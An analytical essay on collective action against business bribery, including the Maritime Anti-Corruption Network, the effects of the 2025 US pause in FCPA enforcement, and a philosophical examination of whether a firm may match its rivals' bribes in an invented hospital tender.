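A company that expects its rivals to bribe can do something other than pay or lose: it can try to get everyone to refuse together. Siemens became an important funder of such efforts because of its own case. In a 2009 settlement with the World Bank, which had financed some of the projects involved, it agreed to spend $100 million over fifteen years on fighting corruption. Siemens money has supported work on cargo clearance in Nigeria, for example, according to CBi's *Maritime Anti-Corruption Network*. (CBi, the Convention on Business Integrity, is a Nigerian anti-corruption group.)

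When firms bidding for a single large contract jointly refuse to pay bribes, they usually sign an integrity pact, a type of agreement Transparency International developed in the 1990s. The government agency and all the bidders promise not to ask for, offer or pay bribes. An independent monitor watches the tender, and a bidder that breaks the promise can lose the contract or be shut out of later ones.

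The two-bidder example helps show when such a promise would work. At middling penalties, each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so a pact that makes each more confident that the other won't bribe could keep both honest without any additional penalty. But if the expected penalty is below 3, a firm that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. The pact then has to bring a real risk of punishment, so having a good monitor matters much more than the promise itself.

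*Business unusual* (Dávid-Barrett, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion about anti-corruption groups in general by treating them as clubs. They can work if membership is demanding, members receive benefits that outsiders do not, and someone checks that members keep their promises. An agency can provide the benefit by accepting bids only from companies that sign the pact. Checking is harder, because a bribe for a large contract can pass through a consultant in a third country, as Siemens's did, and never appear in the tender documents. The agency's officials also have to want an honest tender, and those who would sign the pact may be the ones expecting the bribe.

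Competitors who can meet to promise not to bribe can also agree on who will win a contract, as Siemens and its competitor did in Moscow. Taylor and Benderson (2017), in *The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network*, note that companies seldom share what they have learned about preventing bribery, partly because they worry about being accused of collusion.

### The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network

Shipping companies have made one of the longest-running attempts at joint refusal. A merchant ship has to pass inspections and show permits at every port, where any official who finds fault with its papers can delay it. Most demands are small. Officials asked for cigarettes in 64.5 percent of the incidents shipping companies reported over about ten years, according to Seatrade Maritime's *Over 45,000 incidents of maritime corruption reported in past 10 years*.

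Crews whose employers told them to refuse to pay bribes wanted to know what competitors were doing. BSR, a non-profit business organisation that used to run the Maritime Anti-Corruption Network (MACN), gives that question as one of the reasons for founding MACN in 2011. Benderson (2017), in *Collective action to promote integrity in the maritime sector*, describes the problem much as Siekaczek did: a company that refuses risks delays or lost business unless its competitors refuse too.

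The network now has more than 225 members, including shipowners and companies that send cargo by sea. Members adopt common principles and tell each other which ports are likely to cause trouble. The network also works with governments and local groups to change the procedures that let officials demand bribes. Since 2013, anyone in the industry has been able to report a demand anonymously, and MACN (2026) counts more than 70,000 reports from over 1,350 ports.

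MACN's *A Decade of Reporting* (2022) explains that nobody verifies the reported incidents and that the figures do not account for how busy each port is. Company offices usually submit the reports in batches, so a change in the total may partly reflect how diligently a few companies file them. The reports also record what officials demanded but not whether the ship paid, so they can suggest that officials are asking less often but cannot show that members are keeping their promise to refuse.

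In Argentina, inspectors were demanding large cash payments from ships. The network and a local law firm used the reports to persuade the authorities that there was a problem, and the government adopted new rules for ships carrying dry bulk cargo in 2017, according to BSR's *The Maritime Anti-Corruption Network* (2018). According to UNODC, the United Nations office on drugs and crime, the reforms reduced inspectors' discretion and allowed a company to ask for a second opinion on an inspection. MACN says its members then saw a 90 percent fall in corrupt demands. That figure comes from the companies themselves, but it is plausible that the reforms caused a fall, because an inspector has less power to demand a bribe when somebody else can overrule him.

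Nigeria has the most detailed figures. The network began work there in 2012 with a study of the ports, which found that officials had wide discretion and few standard procedures. Reforms followed, including a manual of port procedures, a government task force to enforce it, and a help desk that a ship can call at any hour. Soji Apampa, who runs CBi, the network's local partner, told Yousouph (2025), in *Nigeria's Maritime Corruption Declines, Cases Drop From 266 In 2019 To 30*, that reported demands for large cash payments had fallen every year:

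| Year | Reported cases |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 266 |
| 2020 | 128 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 48 |
| 2023 | 45 |
| 2024 | 30 |

More than half of that fall came in 2020. MACN thought that reports fell worldwide during the pandemic mostly because crews had less contact with officials and more ports cleared ships electronically, so the reforms probably do not explain the whole fall. But the pandemic cannot explain why cases kept falling afterwards. Ships also seem to get help faster. Before 2019, a case took seven to ten days to resolve, but the authorities now take no more than 24 hours to resolve over 90 percent of the cases that go through the network, according to a MACN statement in Cyprus Shipping News.

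The Suez Canal, which sailors call the Marlboro Canal, has been harder to change. Member companies began a joint campaign in December 2015 to refuse demands there, and the network reports that incidents declined. Yet Splash247's *Suez Canal Authority heeds corruption criticism finally* reported that the canal still topped the network's list of corrupt demands in early 2022. The canal authority responded by asking shipping companies not to hand out facilitating payments. Heavy traffic partly explains the canal's rank, but the authority's request strongly suggests that the practice had not stopped. A help desk for Egypt, opened in October 2021, recorded incidents on only 13 of 593 port calls and resolved all of them, according to the Basel Institute on Governance's *Maritime Anti-Corruption Network (MACN) Egypt*. Ships that register with a help desk have probably already decided to refuse,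 so officials may leave them alone.

Nearly all of these figures come from the network or its partners. The World Bank also concluded, in a case study of the Nigerian ports, that the programme had shown that progress was possible. But a case study cannot easily separate the effect of companies refusing together from the effect of the government's reforms. Taylor and Benderson, who worked for BSR when it ran the network, say that it concentrates on countries whose governments are willing to listen, so its record is a poor guide to what would happen where governments are unwilling.

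### Why refusing together is easier at a port

A port differs from a tender mainly in what happens to one company when the others refuse. Suppose a captain can pay an official a bribe of 2, or refuse and lose 10 through delay if he is the only one refusing. Paying is then cheaper. But if most ships refuse, the official cannot hold them all without blocking the port and attracting his superiors' attention. The delay might then cost each ship only 1, so refusing is cheaper and no captain gains by breaking an agreement to refuse.

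When enforcement is weak, a company bidding for a contract gains by breaking an agreement not to bribe, because if the other bidders refuse, a single bribe is certain to win. Bidders for a large contract therefore need someone to catch and punish any company that cheats, whereas joint refusal at a port can continue without enforcement once enough ships take part.

A shipping company also has a stronger claim to port clearance than a bidder has to a contract. WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, describes ports as monopolies in which officials can extract bribes for routine services. If a ship's papers are in order, the official already has a duty to clear it, so a help desk can call his superior and ask that he do so. No company can demand that a ministry award it a power station contract. Clearing one ship also doesn't prevent another from being cleared, while only one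 bidder can win a contract.

The size of the demand matters less than these differences, although small demands are easier to refuse. The MACN study of Nigerian ports put the average demand there at about $20,600 per vessel between 2019 and 2023, and companies could still resist because they were entitled to the service they were asking for and had someone to call. The approach has been less successful with cargo and the roads leading to the ports, where, according to Apampa, entrenched interests have held up reform.

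## The United States pauses enforcement in 2025

Companies bidding for the same contract have little reason to trust each other's promises not to bribe unless somebody punishes those who cheat. In foreign bribery, that has mostly been the United States, which brought 59 percent of the world's cases against companies between 2000 and 2018, according to *Making Bribery Profitable Again?* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2025). On February 10, 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to stop opening new foreign bribery cases.

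### The order and its reasons

Trump had long opposed the FCPA, but prosecutors enforced it vigorously throughout his first term. Just before signing the order, he told reporters that the law "sounds good on paper but practically it's a disaster", as IBA Global Insight reported in *Trump's 'America First' stamp on foreign bribery enforcement*. He added that many deals never happened because people were afraid to do business, according to Global Relay's *Trump halts enforcement of FCPA, directs AG Bondi to revise guidance*.

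Executive Order 14209, *Pausing Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement* (2025), gave Attorney General Pamela Bondi 180 days to review how her department enforced the Act. During that time she could not open new investigations or cases unless she made an individual exception. She also had to review every existing case and issue new guidelines, and she could propose remedies for past investigations she considered inappropriate.

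The order did not mention the SEC. It also could not repeal a law that Congress had passed, so foreign bribery was still a crime. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring a charge, so a bribe paid during the pause could still lead to a trial under the next president.

Trump argued that national security depends partly on American companies winning critical minerals, deep-water ports and other strategic assets abroad, so prosecuting them for "routine business practices in other nations" harmed the country as well as the companies. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Restores American Competitiveness and Security in FCPA Enforcement*, makes the level-playing-field argument in almost its purest form, objecting that the law bars American companies from "practices common among international competitors".

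Neither document contains the word "bribe". Gutterman argued that the FCPA survived the 1980s because politicians had no reason they could give in public for allowing bribery. Trump attacked the law far more openly than Reagan's officials had, but even he defended "practices" and "deals" rather than bribery.

It is also unclear which practices he meant. The Act already allows facilitating payments, reasonable hospitality and anything the official's own country permits in its written law. If he meant these, companies needed protection from overzealous prosecutors but not from the ban itself. If he meant bribes, he was arguing that American companies should be free to match their rivals' bribes. Trump's remark about frightened executives suggests a third possibility, that companies were giving up lawful business because they could not tell where prosecutors would draw the line. Many companies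 told the GAO much the same in 1981.

The fact sheet gives no estimate of lost contracts. It reports 26 enforcement actions in 2024, at least 31 companies under investigation at the end of that year, and an average of 36 actions a year over the past decade. These figures show how actively the Act was enforced, but they add nothing to the weak evidence from before 1997 on how much business companies lost because of the ban.

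### The guidelines of June 2025

The pause lasted four months. On June 9, Todd Blanche, the Deputy Attorney General, ended it by issuing the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guidelines for Investigations and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA)* (2025). Prosecutors deciding whether to pursue a case must now consider four main factors:

- **Cartels.** Did the bribery help a drug cartel or another international criminal organisation, use its money launderers, or involve officials who also took its bribes?
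- **Harm to American companies.** Did the bribery deprive "specific and identifiable" American companies of a fair chance to compete, or otherwise cause them economic injury?
- **National security.** Did it involve defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure?
- **Seriousness.** Were there large payments, elaborate concealment or obstruction of justice, as opposed to small courtesies? Prosecutors should also ask whether another country is able and willing to take the case.

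The list is not exhaustive, and the Department's ordinary principles of prosecution still apply. A senior official must approve every new investigation. Prosecutors should focus on guilty individuals and consider from the start how an investigation might hurt a company's employees and lawful business.

The second factor reverses the level-playing-field argument. Trump complained in the order that American companies could not do what their rivals did, but under the guidelines American prosecutors should punish those rivals' bribes on behalf of the companies that obeyed the law. Blanche added in a footnote that the largest FCPA cases had been "overwhelmingly" against foreign companies. Most American cases against companies between 2000 and 2018 were against American ones, but foreign companies received the heaviest penalties. This weakens the case for the order, because the enforcement Trump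 paused had been costing America's competitors a great deal.

Many cases could still qualify under the second factor, since the Justice Department's 1983 letter to Congress showed that alleged bribers often had American competitors. But the factor gives prosecutors no reason to pursue a company whose bribes hurt only foreign rivals, while it makes a foreign company a priority if its bribes hurt an American one.

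Blanche wrote that prosecutors would not choose cases by the nationality of the accused, but choosing them by the nationality of the victim will often have a similar result. That practice is also in tension with Article 5 of the OECD Convention, which forbids prosecutors from considering the national economic interest. The Department could reasonably defend the second factor by saying that prosecutors everywhere give priority to victims at home. That defence does not justify one of the guidelines' two stated aims, limiting "undue burdens" on American companies abroad.

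### Fewer cases and fewer prosecutors

New cases fell sharply. The table uses the counts in WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026), which include related offences, such as laundering bribe money, and every individual charged. That probably explains why WilmerHale's total for 2024 is higher than the White House's (38 versus 26).

| New actions | Yearly average, 2017–2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
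| Justice Department | more than 40 | 18 | 28 | 7 |
| SEC | about 14 | 9 | 10 | 0 |

The SEC brought no FCPA cases in 2025, its first full year without one in 25 years. The Justice Department brought seven actions, only two of them against companies. Companies agreed to pay American authorities about $118 million in 2025, down from more than $1.58 billion in 2024, although $661 million of the 2024 total came from a single guilty plea by the commodity trader Gunvor.

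Some of this decline had other causes. New administrations often start slowly, and the Justice Department's count had already fallen to 18 or 19 actions a year between 2021 and 2023. Even so, seven is the lowest number since WilmerHale began counting in 2010.

The Department also announced that it had closed about half of the investigations it inherited, but it did not publish a list. In September 2025, the Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025) identified only one closure that a company had publicly confirmed. That investigation concerned Toyota, whose Thai subsidiary had allegedly paid a judge $18 million to overturn a $320 million judgment. Prosecutors also dropped charges against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company. According to Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Winter Review 2026* (2026),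 they released several companies early from settlements or outside monitoring, including non-American companies such as Glencore and ABB, which are both based in Switzerland.

WilmerHale reports that the Justice Department's FCPA unit shrank from about 40 prosecutors in mid-2024 to 22, but the Global Anticorruption Blog had heard that it went from 35 to 10. The head of the SEC's FCPA unit and his deputy retired in April 2025. Nobody publicly replaced them, and the unit appears to have closed.

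### Cases after the pause

Some enforcement continued. In August 2025 the American insurer Liberty Mutual agreed to give up $4.7 million in profits from bribery in India, and the Department declined to prosecute. TIGO Guatemala, a telephone company, accounted for the year's $118 million. Prosecutors also indicted Smartmatic, a voting technology company. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End FCPA Update* (2026) describes this as the first indictment of a corporation under the Act in 15 years.

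Enforcement stayed slow in 2026. The SEC had brought no new FCPA case by mid-July, according to Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026). That month Scoular, a Nebraska agricultural company, agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it used customs brokers to bribe Mexican border officials to let shipments through, Law360 reported in *Scoular Agrees To $10M Deal Resolving Mexico Bribe Case*. The Justice Department had lost three more FCPA prosecutors in June but was advertising for replacements.

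Several individuals have also pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Morrison Foerster reports that in August a jury convicted Asante Berko, a former investment banker, over a scheme to bribe Ghanaian officials for a power-plant contract, and that in October the judge denied him a new trial. Also in October, Charles Finkel, a former executive of a Swiss printing company's Brazilian subsidiary, pleaded guilty to conspiring in a scheme that paid a tax official more than $14 million. The BizJet sales manager pleaded guilty nine days later, and in November the Department announced its first case against a foreign official for taking bribes.

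These cases show that prosecutors still use the law, but they are weaker evidence of what will happen to a company that bribes today. Finkel's scheme involved a contract awarded in 2008, and BizJet itself settled in 2012. Convictions like these come from investigations that began years ago, so they could continue for some time even if prosecutors opened few new investigations.

Prosecutors have dropped other old cases. In November 2024 they charged Gautam Adani, one of India's richest men, over an alleged plan to pay about $265 million in bribes for solar-power contracts. In May 2026 they asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that India could handle the matter better than prosecutors in New York. Miller & Chevalier's *FCPA Summer Review 2026* (2026) describes reports that Adani's lawyers had mentioned a $10 billion investment in the United States during talks with the Department.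 Prosecutors said this had not influenced them, and Adani swore that he knew of no promise made in return for the dismissal. But the judge had found their first explanation inadequate. The episode shows that when prosecutors can consider national economic interests, their decisions can invite suspicion even if they use that discretion properly.

### What investors expected

Because the order came as a surprise, Crippa and his co-authors could use share prices to study what investors thought FCPA enforcement had been costing companies. Their study, published in the journal *International Organization*, covers 261 companies that trade in the United States and had faced an FCPA investigation or case.

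A company's shares might rise on a given day for many reasons, so they first estimated what would have happened without the order. For each company, they looked at 411 large American companies with no FCPA history and found the combination whose shares had best tracked its own over the previous few weeks. They then used that combination to predict the company's return on February 10, and subtracted:

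abnormal return = actual return − predicted return.

If a share rose by 1.5 percent and the prediction was 0.8 percent, its abnormal return was 0.7 percentage points. The average abnormal return across the 261 companies was 0.69 points. The twelve companies known to be under investigation at the time had gained more than 4 points by the end of the week. A comparison group of 236 companies, similar in size, industry and foreign operations but with no FCPA history, showed no detectable effect.

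The order lowered the expected penalty for bribery, and investors immediately put a higher value on the companies most likely to be penalized. This is good evidence that the threat of enforcement was a real cost to those companies. It is also consistent with the estimate by Karpoff and his colleagues that penalties were far too small to deter bribery, because a penalty can be worth avoiding and still be smaller than the profit from a bribe.

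The study's estimate that the companies gained about $39 billion in total is less reliable than its estimate of the average percentage return. The average return counts every company equally, but the total depends heavily on a few giants, some of which gained more than $10 billion each. A small error in predicting the price of one such company could shift the total by billions. The average gain of about $160 million per company also seems too large to consist only of avoided fines. The average FCPA fine is about $150 million, and a little over 40 percent of FCPA actions lead to another against the same company within ten years, so the expected saving would be roughly $60 million. Investors may also have counted legal fees and the profits from future bribes, or the estimate may be too high. A second method, which followed prices for more than a month, gives an average gain of $6.5 billion.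 Across 261 companies that would be about $1.7 trillion, which is implausibly large for the effect of a bribery law.

The study does not show that honest American companies had been losing contracts. Crippa and his co-authors argue that if the FCPA had burdened every multinational, as Trump claimed, the companies with no FCPA history should have gained too. Their result counts against the idea that the order saved every multinational a great deal in compliance costs, but it is weak evidence about whether honest companies had lost contracts. A company that refuses to bribe gains nothing from permission to bribe unless it changes its mind. If it had been losing business to corrupt rivals, it would go on losing it, so investors would have had no reason to pay more for its shares, however large its past losses were.

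The comparison also has a weakness that could favour Trump's side. The researchers matched companies by how many countries they worked in, but not by how corrupt those countries were. Companies with an FCPA history may do more of their business in corrupt places, where the order could have helped honest companies too, for example by making investigations less likely.

However, Toyota and Siemens, which compete with American companies, were among the companies that gained the most market value. A policy meant to help American business against foreign rivals should not have made those rivals more valuable.

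### The case for the order and the case against it

The best justification for the order is that other countries enforce their bribery bans unevenly. If an official is taking bribes for a port contract, an American company that fears prosecution loses it to a Chinese state-owned company that doesn't. Without that fear, the American company could bribe too and have a chance of winning. Anyone who thinks control of the port matters strategically will see this as a serious gain.

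The same order works differently against a European rival. In the two-bidder example, removing the American company's penalty while the European's remains lets the American company bribe and keep 8, instead of the 5 it could expect if both were honest. This gives it an advantage over its rival instead of levelling the field. If the European company had mainly feared American prosecutors, the order frees both companies to bribe, and each ends up with 4 instead of 5, with the difference going to the official. Trump's order did not distinguish between these situations, even though the case for it depends on the first.

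The complaint about vague and unpredictable enforcement was reasonable too, but stopping enforcement was a strange remedy. Clearer guidance would have helped companies that wanted to obey the law without helping those that did not. A year later, Anderson's *Making Sense of the Pause, Reset and Emergent Risk in FCPA Enforcement* describes the result as "active but less predictable". Companies seem to have good reason to keep their compliance departments, since a later administration could prosecute bribes paid now.

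In the 1970s, Gulf Oil's former chairman had wanted a legal excuse for refusing to pay bribes. The pause also weakened that excuse, because an official who knows that American prosecutors have other priorities is less likely to accept it. Nephew's *A Year Later* (2026) argues more broadly that the pause and the staff cuts have damaged American leadership against corruption as well as enforcement at home.

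The administration has used the complaint about unfair competition to demand more enforcement from other countries. In June 2026 the U.S. Trade Representative cited Brazil's failure to do enough about bribery and corruption as one of the reasons for a proposed 25 percent tariff on Brazilian imports, and the tariff was approved the following month. Like the second factor in the guidelines, this reasoning treats corruption abroad as a burden on American business. It is hard to reconcile with the fact sheet's complaint that American companies could not use practices common among their competitors.

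### How other countries responded

European governments have so far mostly moved towards stricter enforcement since the American pause, which suggests that governments do not always follow their rivals. Within weeks of the order, Britain, France and Switzerland formed a task force and promised to step up prosecutions of foreign bribery. Crippa and his co-authors had feared that other governments might relax their own enforcement and that the OECD Convention might unravel in practice.

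In April 2026 the Council of the European Union adopted an anti-corruption directive that gives member states common definitions of bribery and other offences and sets a minimum level for their maximum penalties. Each state must also have a national strategy and specialised anti-corruption units. In the same month Germany introduced a bill to raise the maximum fine on a company from €10 million to €40 million when a manager commits an intentional offence. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe's Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees such steps as a commitment to uphold anti-corruption norms even without the United States.

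The OECD Convention's record shows that countries find it easier to pass anti-bribery laws than to enforce them, and results so far are modest. In May 2026 Britain's Serious Fraud Office settled with Ultra Electronics over alleged bribery in Oman and Algeria, the office's first such settlement since 2021. The company will pay a £10 million fine and £4.8 million in costs, which is small by American standards. In June a London jury acquitted a former Nigerian oil minister of taking bribes from oil executives.

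Other members of the OECD's Working Group on Bribery had already voiced concern about the pause, but the group can only criticise. A post on the Global Anticorruption Blog expressed hope that having to explain American policy to the group in December 2025 might restrain the administration.

Britain's Bribery Act applies to foreign companies that do part of their business in Britain, which includes many large American ones. If the United States now stops prosecuting its exporters for bribery, Britain can prosecute them instead. American prosecutors used similarly broad jurisdiction after 1998 to pursue European companies whose own governments did not prosecute them.

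## A bidder whose rivals all pay: the moral argument tested

Weaker enforcement makes bribery safer for the firm that pays, but no less harmful to others. Whether a firm is morally justified in matching its rivals' bribes is therefore a separate question from whether it will be prosecuted. Lockheed and Siemens are awkward cases for testing the moral argument because neither could show that its rivals were paying. In an invented case, we can assume that the rivals pay.

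A health ministry has $40 million to buy intensive-care equipment for newborn babies in twelve public hospitals, and four companies have each offered 100 units at that price. One company's equipment is the best, and about 30 more babies would survive each year with it than with the next best. That company would earn a profit of $8 million from the sale. Shortly before the decision, it learns that each of its three rivals has given the minister $1 million. Its local agent says that $2 million would win the contract. If the company refuses to pay, one of the rivals will win. Is it morally permissible for the company to pay the bribe?

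### What the company would be buying

The company can argue that it would be paying the minister to make the right decision. Drake (2021), in *Bribery and Business*, finds three elements in most philosophical accounts of a bribe: a payment or offer, an intention behind it, and some wrongdoing that the payer intends to bring about. If the minister ought to choose the best equipment, and the company pays him to choose it, the wrongdoing seems to be missing.

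The philosophers Thomas Carson and Michael Philips debated in the 1980s what makes taking a bribe wrong. According to Drake, both held that a briber pays for something incompatible with the duties of the official's position. Carson argued in *Bribery and implicit agreements* (1987) that an official who takes a bribe breaks a promise, stated or implied, that came with the job, so taking one is prima facie wrong, meaning wrong unless something weightier justifies it. Philips replied in *Bribery, consent and prima facie duty* (1987) that bribe takers break such promises less often than Carson thought, and that taking a bribe is not prima facie wrong in every context.

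Philips's position is attractive when the office is evil. A concentration camp guard who takes money to let prisoners escape may be breaking a promise to his superiors, but it is hard to see why that promise should count for anything. Pritchard (1998), in *Bribery*, uses the same example to argue that bribing the guard still needs a justification, though one is easy to find. The escape is permissible on either view, and they disagree only about whether there was any moral objection to outweigh.

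The hospital case does not depend on who is right. Even a minister who took power in a coup and never promised anybody anything would have a duty to sick babies, because he decides which equipment keeps them alive. Lee (1998), in *Bribery, Extortion, and Conflict of Interest*, calls such duties positional and gives the example of a lifeguard, who has a duty to a drowning child that bystanders do not have. Kendall D'Andrade made a related point in 1985, summarised in PhilArchive's *Results for 'Bribery'*, that a bribe involves not only the two people making the deal but also a third party with a prior claim on the bribe taker's loyalty. Here the third party is the hospitals and their patients.

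This also answers the company's defence. The minister's duty is to compare the equipment and choose the best. He fails in that duty if he gives the contract to whoever pays him most, even if that bidder happens to make the best machine. If a rival raised its offer to $3 million, he would choose the rival, so the company would be buying his favour rather than winning on merit.

The company also could not call the money a facilitating payment, because the minister is selling his choice among four bidders.

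The company might instead claim to be a victim of extortion, since the minister will not listen to a bidder who has not paid. But he is withholding a fair hearing, not a contract the company already has a right to. If the company offered him $2 million to let independent doctors test all four machines and to accept their verdict, it would be paying for a fair hearing, which would be much easier to defend. The payment the agent proposed would win the contract whatever the doctors would have said.

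### Green's five conditions

Ronald Green, an ethicist at Dartmouth College, tried to work out when other people's bad behaviour justifies joining in. Green, in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), proposed five conditions, which turn on these questions:

1. Would refusing bring unavoidable harm on us, or on people we are responsible for?
2. Would joining in directly harm others?
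3. Would joining in encourage others to behave badly?
4. Would refusing discourage them from it?
5. Would refusing unavoidably lead to greater harm to other people?

Joining in is easier to justify when the answers to the first and last questions are yes and the other three answers are no. Green wanted a justification, not just an excuse. A justified person deserves no blame, whereas someone with an excuse has done something impermissible but may escape blame because of, say, ignorance or incapacity.

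The company would lose something by refusing, but Green's first condition requires the harm to be unavoidable, which he says calls for an impartial look at the alternatives. A company that could avoid hardship only by going out of business would meet this condition. The hospital company, if otherwise healthy, can sell its machines elsewhere, and $8 million of lost profit is more a disappointment than a harm. I will return to the case in which losing the contract would close the company.

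The second condition is harder to apply, because the harm depends on where the $2 million comes from. If it comes out of the company's profit, the shareholders bear most of the cost. But if the company recovers the money by delivering 95 units of equipment instead of 100, the hospitals are five units short. Citizens are also worse off when a minister sells decisions, though he was doing that before the company arrived.

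For the third and fourth conditions, Green asks what would happen if everyone knew that people in this position were allowed to act this way, not just what one secret payment would cause. He calls this treating the conduct as a public rule. The hospital company would have to accept a rule such as "a bidder may bribe if it believes its rivals have bribed and its product is the best". Most bidders think well of their own products, and many suspect their rivals, so nearly all of them could pay with a clear conscience under that rule. The third condition therefore counts heavily against the company.

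It is less clear whether refusing would discourage anyone. The three rivals have already paid, and a fourth bidder's honesty won't get their money back. The philosopher Kurt Baier, whom Green discusses, thought that if others are going to misbehave regardless, there is no reason to make the sacrifice alone. Green objects that Baier may have considered only the direct effects. One refusal will not save this tender, but a company known to refuse may get fewer demands in later ones, and a minister who finds that some good suppliers will not pay has a reason to keep at least part of the process honest. I think the company is entitled to say that its refusal would probably discourage nobody this year, but not that a policy of refusing would discourage nobody.

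The fifth condition helps the company's case most. Refusing to pay would mean worse equipment and, over ten years, about 300 deaths. Green calls this the "Judenrat condition", after the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe, whose members often argued that they had to cooperate with German crimes to prevent even worse suffering. He accepts the moral logic of their argument but adds that its factual claims usually proved tragically wrong.

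Green does not let this condition alone decide a case. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a murderer who offers to spare twenty people if you kill one. If only the lives at stake mattered, you should accept. But if people generally accepted such offers, anyone who wanted someone killed could arrange it by threatening to kill more people. Similarly, if companies will pay whenever enough patients are at risk, the minister can demand the largest bribes for the equipment patients need most.

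In a case about payments demanded abroad, Green decides against paying. He also gives practical reasons: refusing may prevent further extortion of the company in that country, and paying may harm its policies and its standing at home. His conditions would still allow a payment that prevents a much greater harm without inviting more demands. The hospital company fails mainly on the requirement not to invite more demands.

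### De George's reply

Richard De George, another business ethicist, thought Green had given the "everybody's doing it" excuse too much credit. De George (1991), in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, begins by noting that children try the excuse on their parents without success, and that business people use it to defend bribes in countries where everyone else pays them. He contrasts them with Abraham, who pleaded with God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men could be found there, but did not claim that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

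This is right as an objection to the bare excuse, and the hospital case shows why. If only one rival had paid the minister and the other two were honest, the company would still lose by refusing, the equipment would still be worse, and the same number of babies would die. Nearly all of the argument for paying would remain, although most of the bidders would be honest. So the argument depends mainly on one rival having paid a minister who takes bribes, and very little on how many others did the same.

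Green's conditions survive this objection because they don't treat prevalence itself as a justification. Under them, other people's behaviour matters only through its effects, which are sometimes large. A driver who keeps to the speed limit when all the traffic is going faster may cause an accident, so the safest speed depends partly on how fast the others are driving. Prevalence also affects how much a refusal achieves. Refusing helps to keep bribery unusual when one bidder in ten bribes, but may achieve little beyond losing the sale when nine in ten do.

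A company that matches its rivals' bribes adds to the money corrupting the minister, unlike the driver in the traffic example, who reduces the danger to other cars by matching their speed.

Green answered De George the same year in *Everyone's Doing It* (1991), which refers to Green's reading of Kant's categorical imperative as a "legislative" metaphor, in which someone deciding how to act imagines making a law. This seems to me the most useful part of the exchange for judging bribery. A legislator who could choose between "any bidder may pay if the others do" and "no bidder may pay" would have no reason to choose the first, so the company is asking for a permission it would not write into law itself.

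### How another bidder raises the price

In the hospital case, the company's bribe would add to its rivals' bribes, whereas people who say their bribe changes nothing usually assume it replaces somebody else's. The minister already has $3 million from the three rivals, and he will have $5 million if the company pays. One of the rivals might then pay more to catch up.

The claim looks more plausible if the minister collects only from the winner. Suppose he lets the bidders raise their offers until only one is left, and that the three rivals would pay at most $6 million, $4 million and $3 million. Without the hospital company, the strongest rival needs to offer just over $4 million, because the second-strongest drops out there. The table shows what happens when the hospital company joins.

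| Most the company would pay | Who wins | Bribe the minister receives |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Strongest rival | Just over $4 million |
| $3.5 million | Strongest rival | Just over $4 million |
| $5 million | Strongest rival | Just over $5 million |
| $8 million | The company | Just over $6 million |

If the company is willing to spend its whole profit of $8 million, it wins, and the minister gets about $2 million more than he would have without it. If it would stop at $5 million, it loses and pays nothing, yet the minister still gets an extra $1 million. In every row of the table, somebody would have bribed the minister anyway, but he would have received the same amount only where the company drops out too early to raise the winning bribe.

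The exception is when two rivals would each have paid up to $6 million. They would have pushed the bribe to that level by themselves, so the company could win without raising it further. The claim that refusing changes nothing therefore holds best where rivals' bidding against each other would already have used up nearly all of the strongest rival's profit. A company that relies on this claim has to know the most its rivals would pay, which is harder to find out than whether they have paid.

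A larger bribe also has effects after the tender. If the ministry is worth $6 million to whoever runs it instead of $4 million, dishonest politicians will try harder to get the job, and the officials below the minister will expect a share. *Must They Use Bribery to Keep Overseas Business Competitive?*, by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, made this objection soon after the FCPA became law, in reply to a magazine article that defended overseas bribery. Nader wrote that when companies sell through bribes "the ante keeps going up", so small exporters cannot compete. His most striking example, taken from David Boulton's book on Lockheed, was in Indonesia, where the company's representatives discovered that a bidder offering larger bribes than theirs was one of Lockheed's own subsidiaries.

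### Does the best equipment win?

The argument from the 300 babies is the company's most serious one, and the fact that the company stands to profit is no reason to dismiss it. If the facts are exactly as described, and the payment stays secret, is never repeated and comes out of profit, paying might well do more good than harm.

But at most one bidder in any tender can have the best equipment, so the argument could never excuse the other three. Nor does a contest in bribes favour that bidder, since the winner is whoever has the most money left over after making the product. In the table, the company won because it could spend up to $8 million. Better equipment often costs more to make, and if these machines cost the company an extra $3 million, it could spend only $5 million. It would then lose to the rival willing to pay $6 million, after pushing up the bribe that rival pays.

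Nader described a real bidder in roughly the hospital company's position. He wrote that Grumman, an American aircraft maker, was almost certain to sell Japan a superior plane until Lockheed's fixers won the order for its Starfighter, one of the most crash-prone planes in aviation history. Nader was campaigning against corporate bribery and had no reason to be generous to Lockheed, but if he was right about the planes, Grumman could have argued that paying a larger bribe than Lockheed's would save pilots' lives.

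A company that is paying for the patients' sake should be willing to take the whole bribe out of its profit, even if it then earns nothing from the contract. It should also have tried whatever might help the babies without a bribe, such as publishing the trial results or asking the hospitals' doctors to object to the worse equipment. A company that fails both tests is using the babies to defend a payment it wants to make for other reasons.

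### Unfairness and the people outside the contest

The company is right to complain that its rivals and the minister treated it unfairly. It spent money on better equipment, expecting the ministry to compare the bids, and its rivals' bribes made the comparison meaningless. But if the company also bribed the minister, it would do nothing to the rivals except take away a contract they should not have had, and it would affect the hospitals and patients, who have done the company no wrong.

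In some contests, answering a rival's foul with another affects only the players. Two poker players who each know the other is cheating may have little to complain about. Turow (1985), in *What's wrong with bribery*, argues that bribery violates a basic notion of equality and weakens the institutions in which it takes place. On that account, a second bribe may restore some equality between the two bidders, but it further weakens the ministry and does nothing for citizens who cannot afford to buy a decision.

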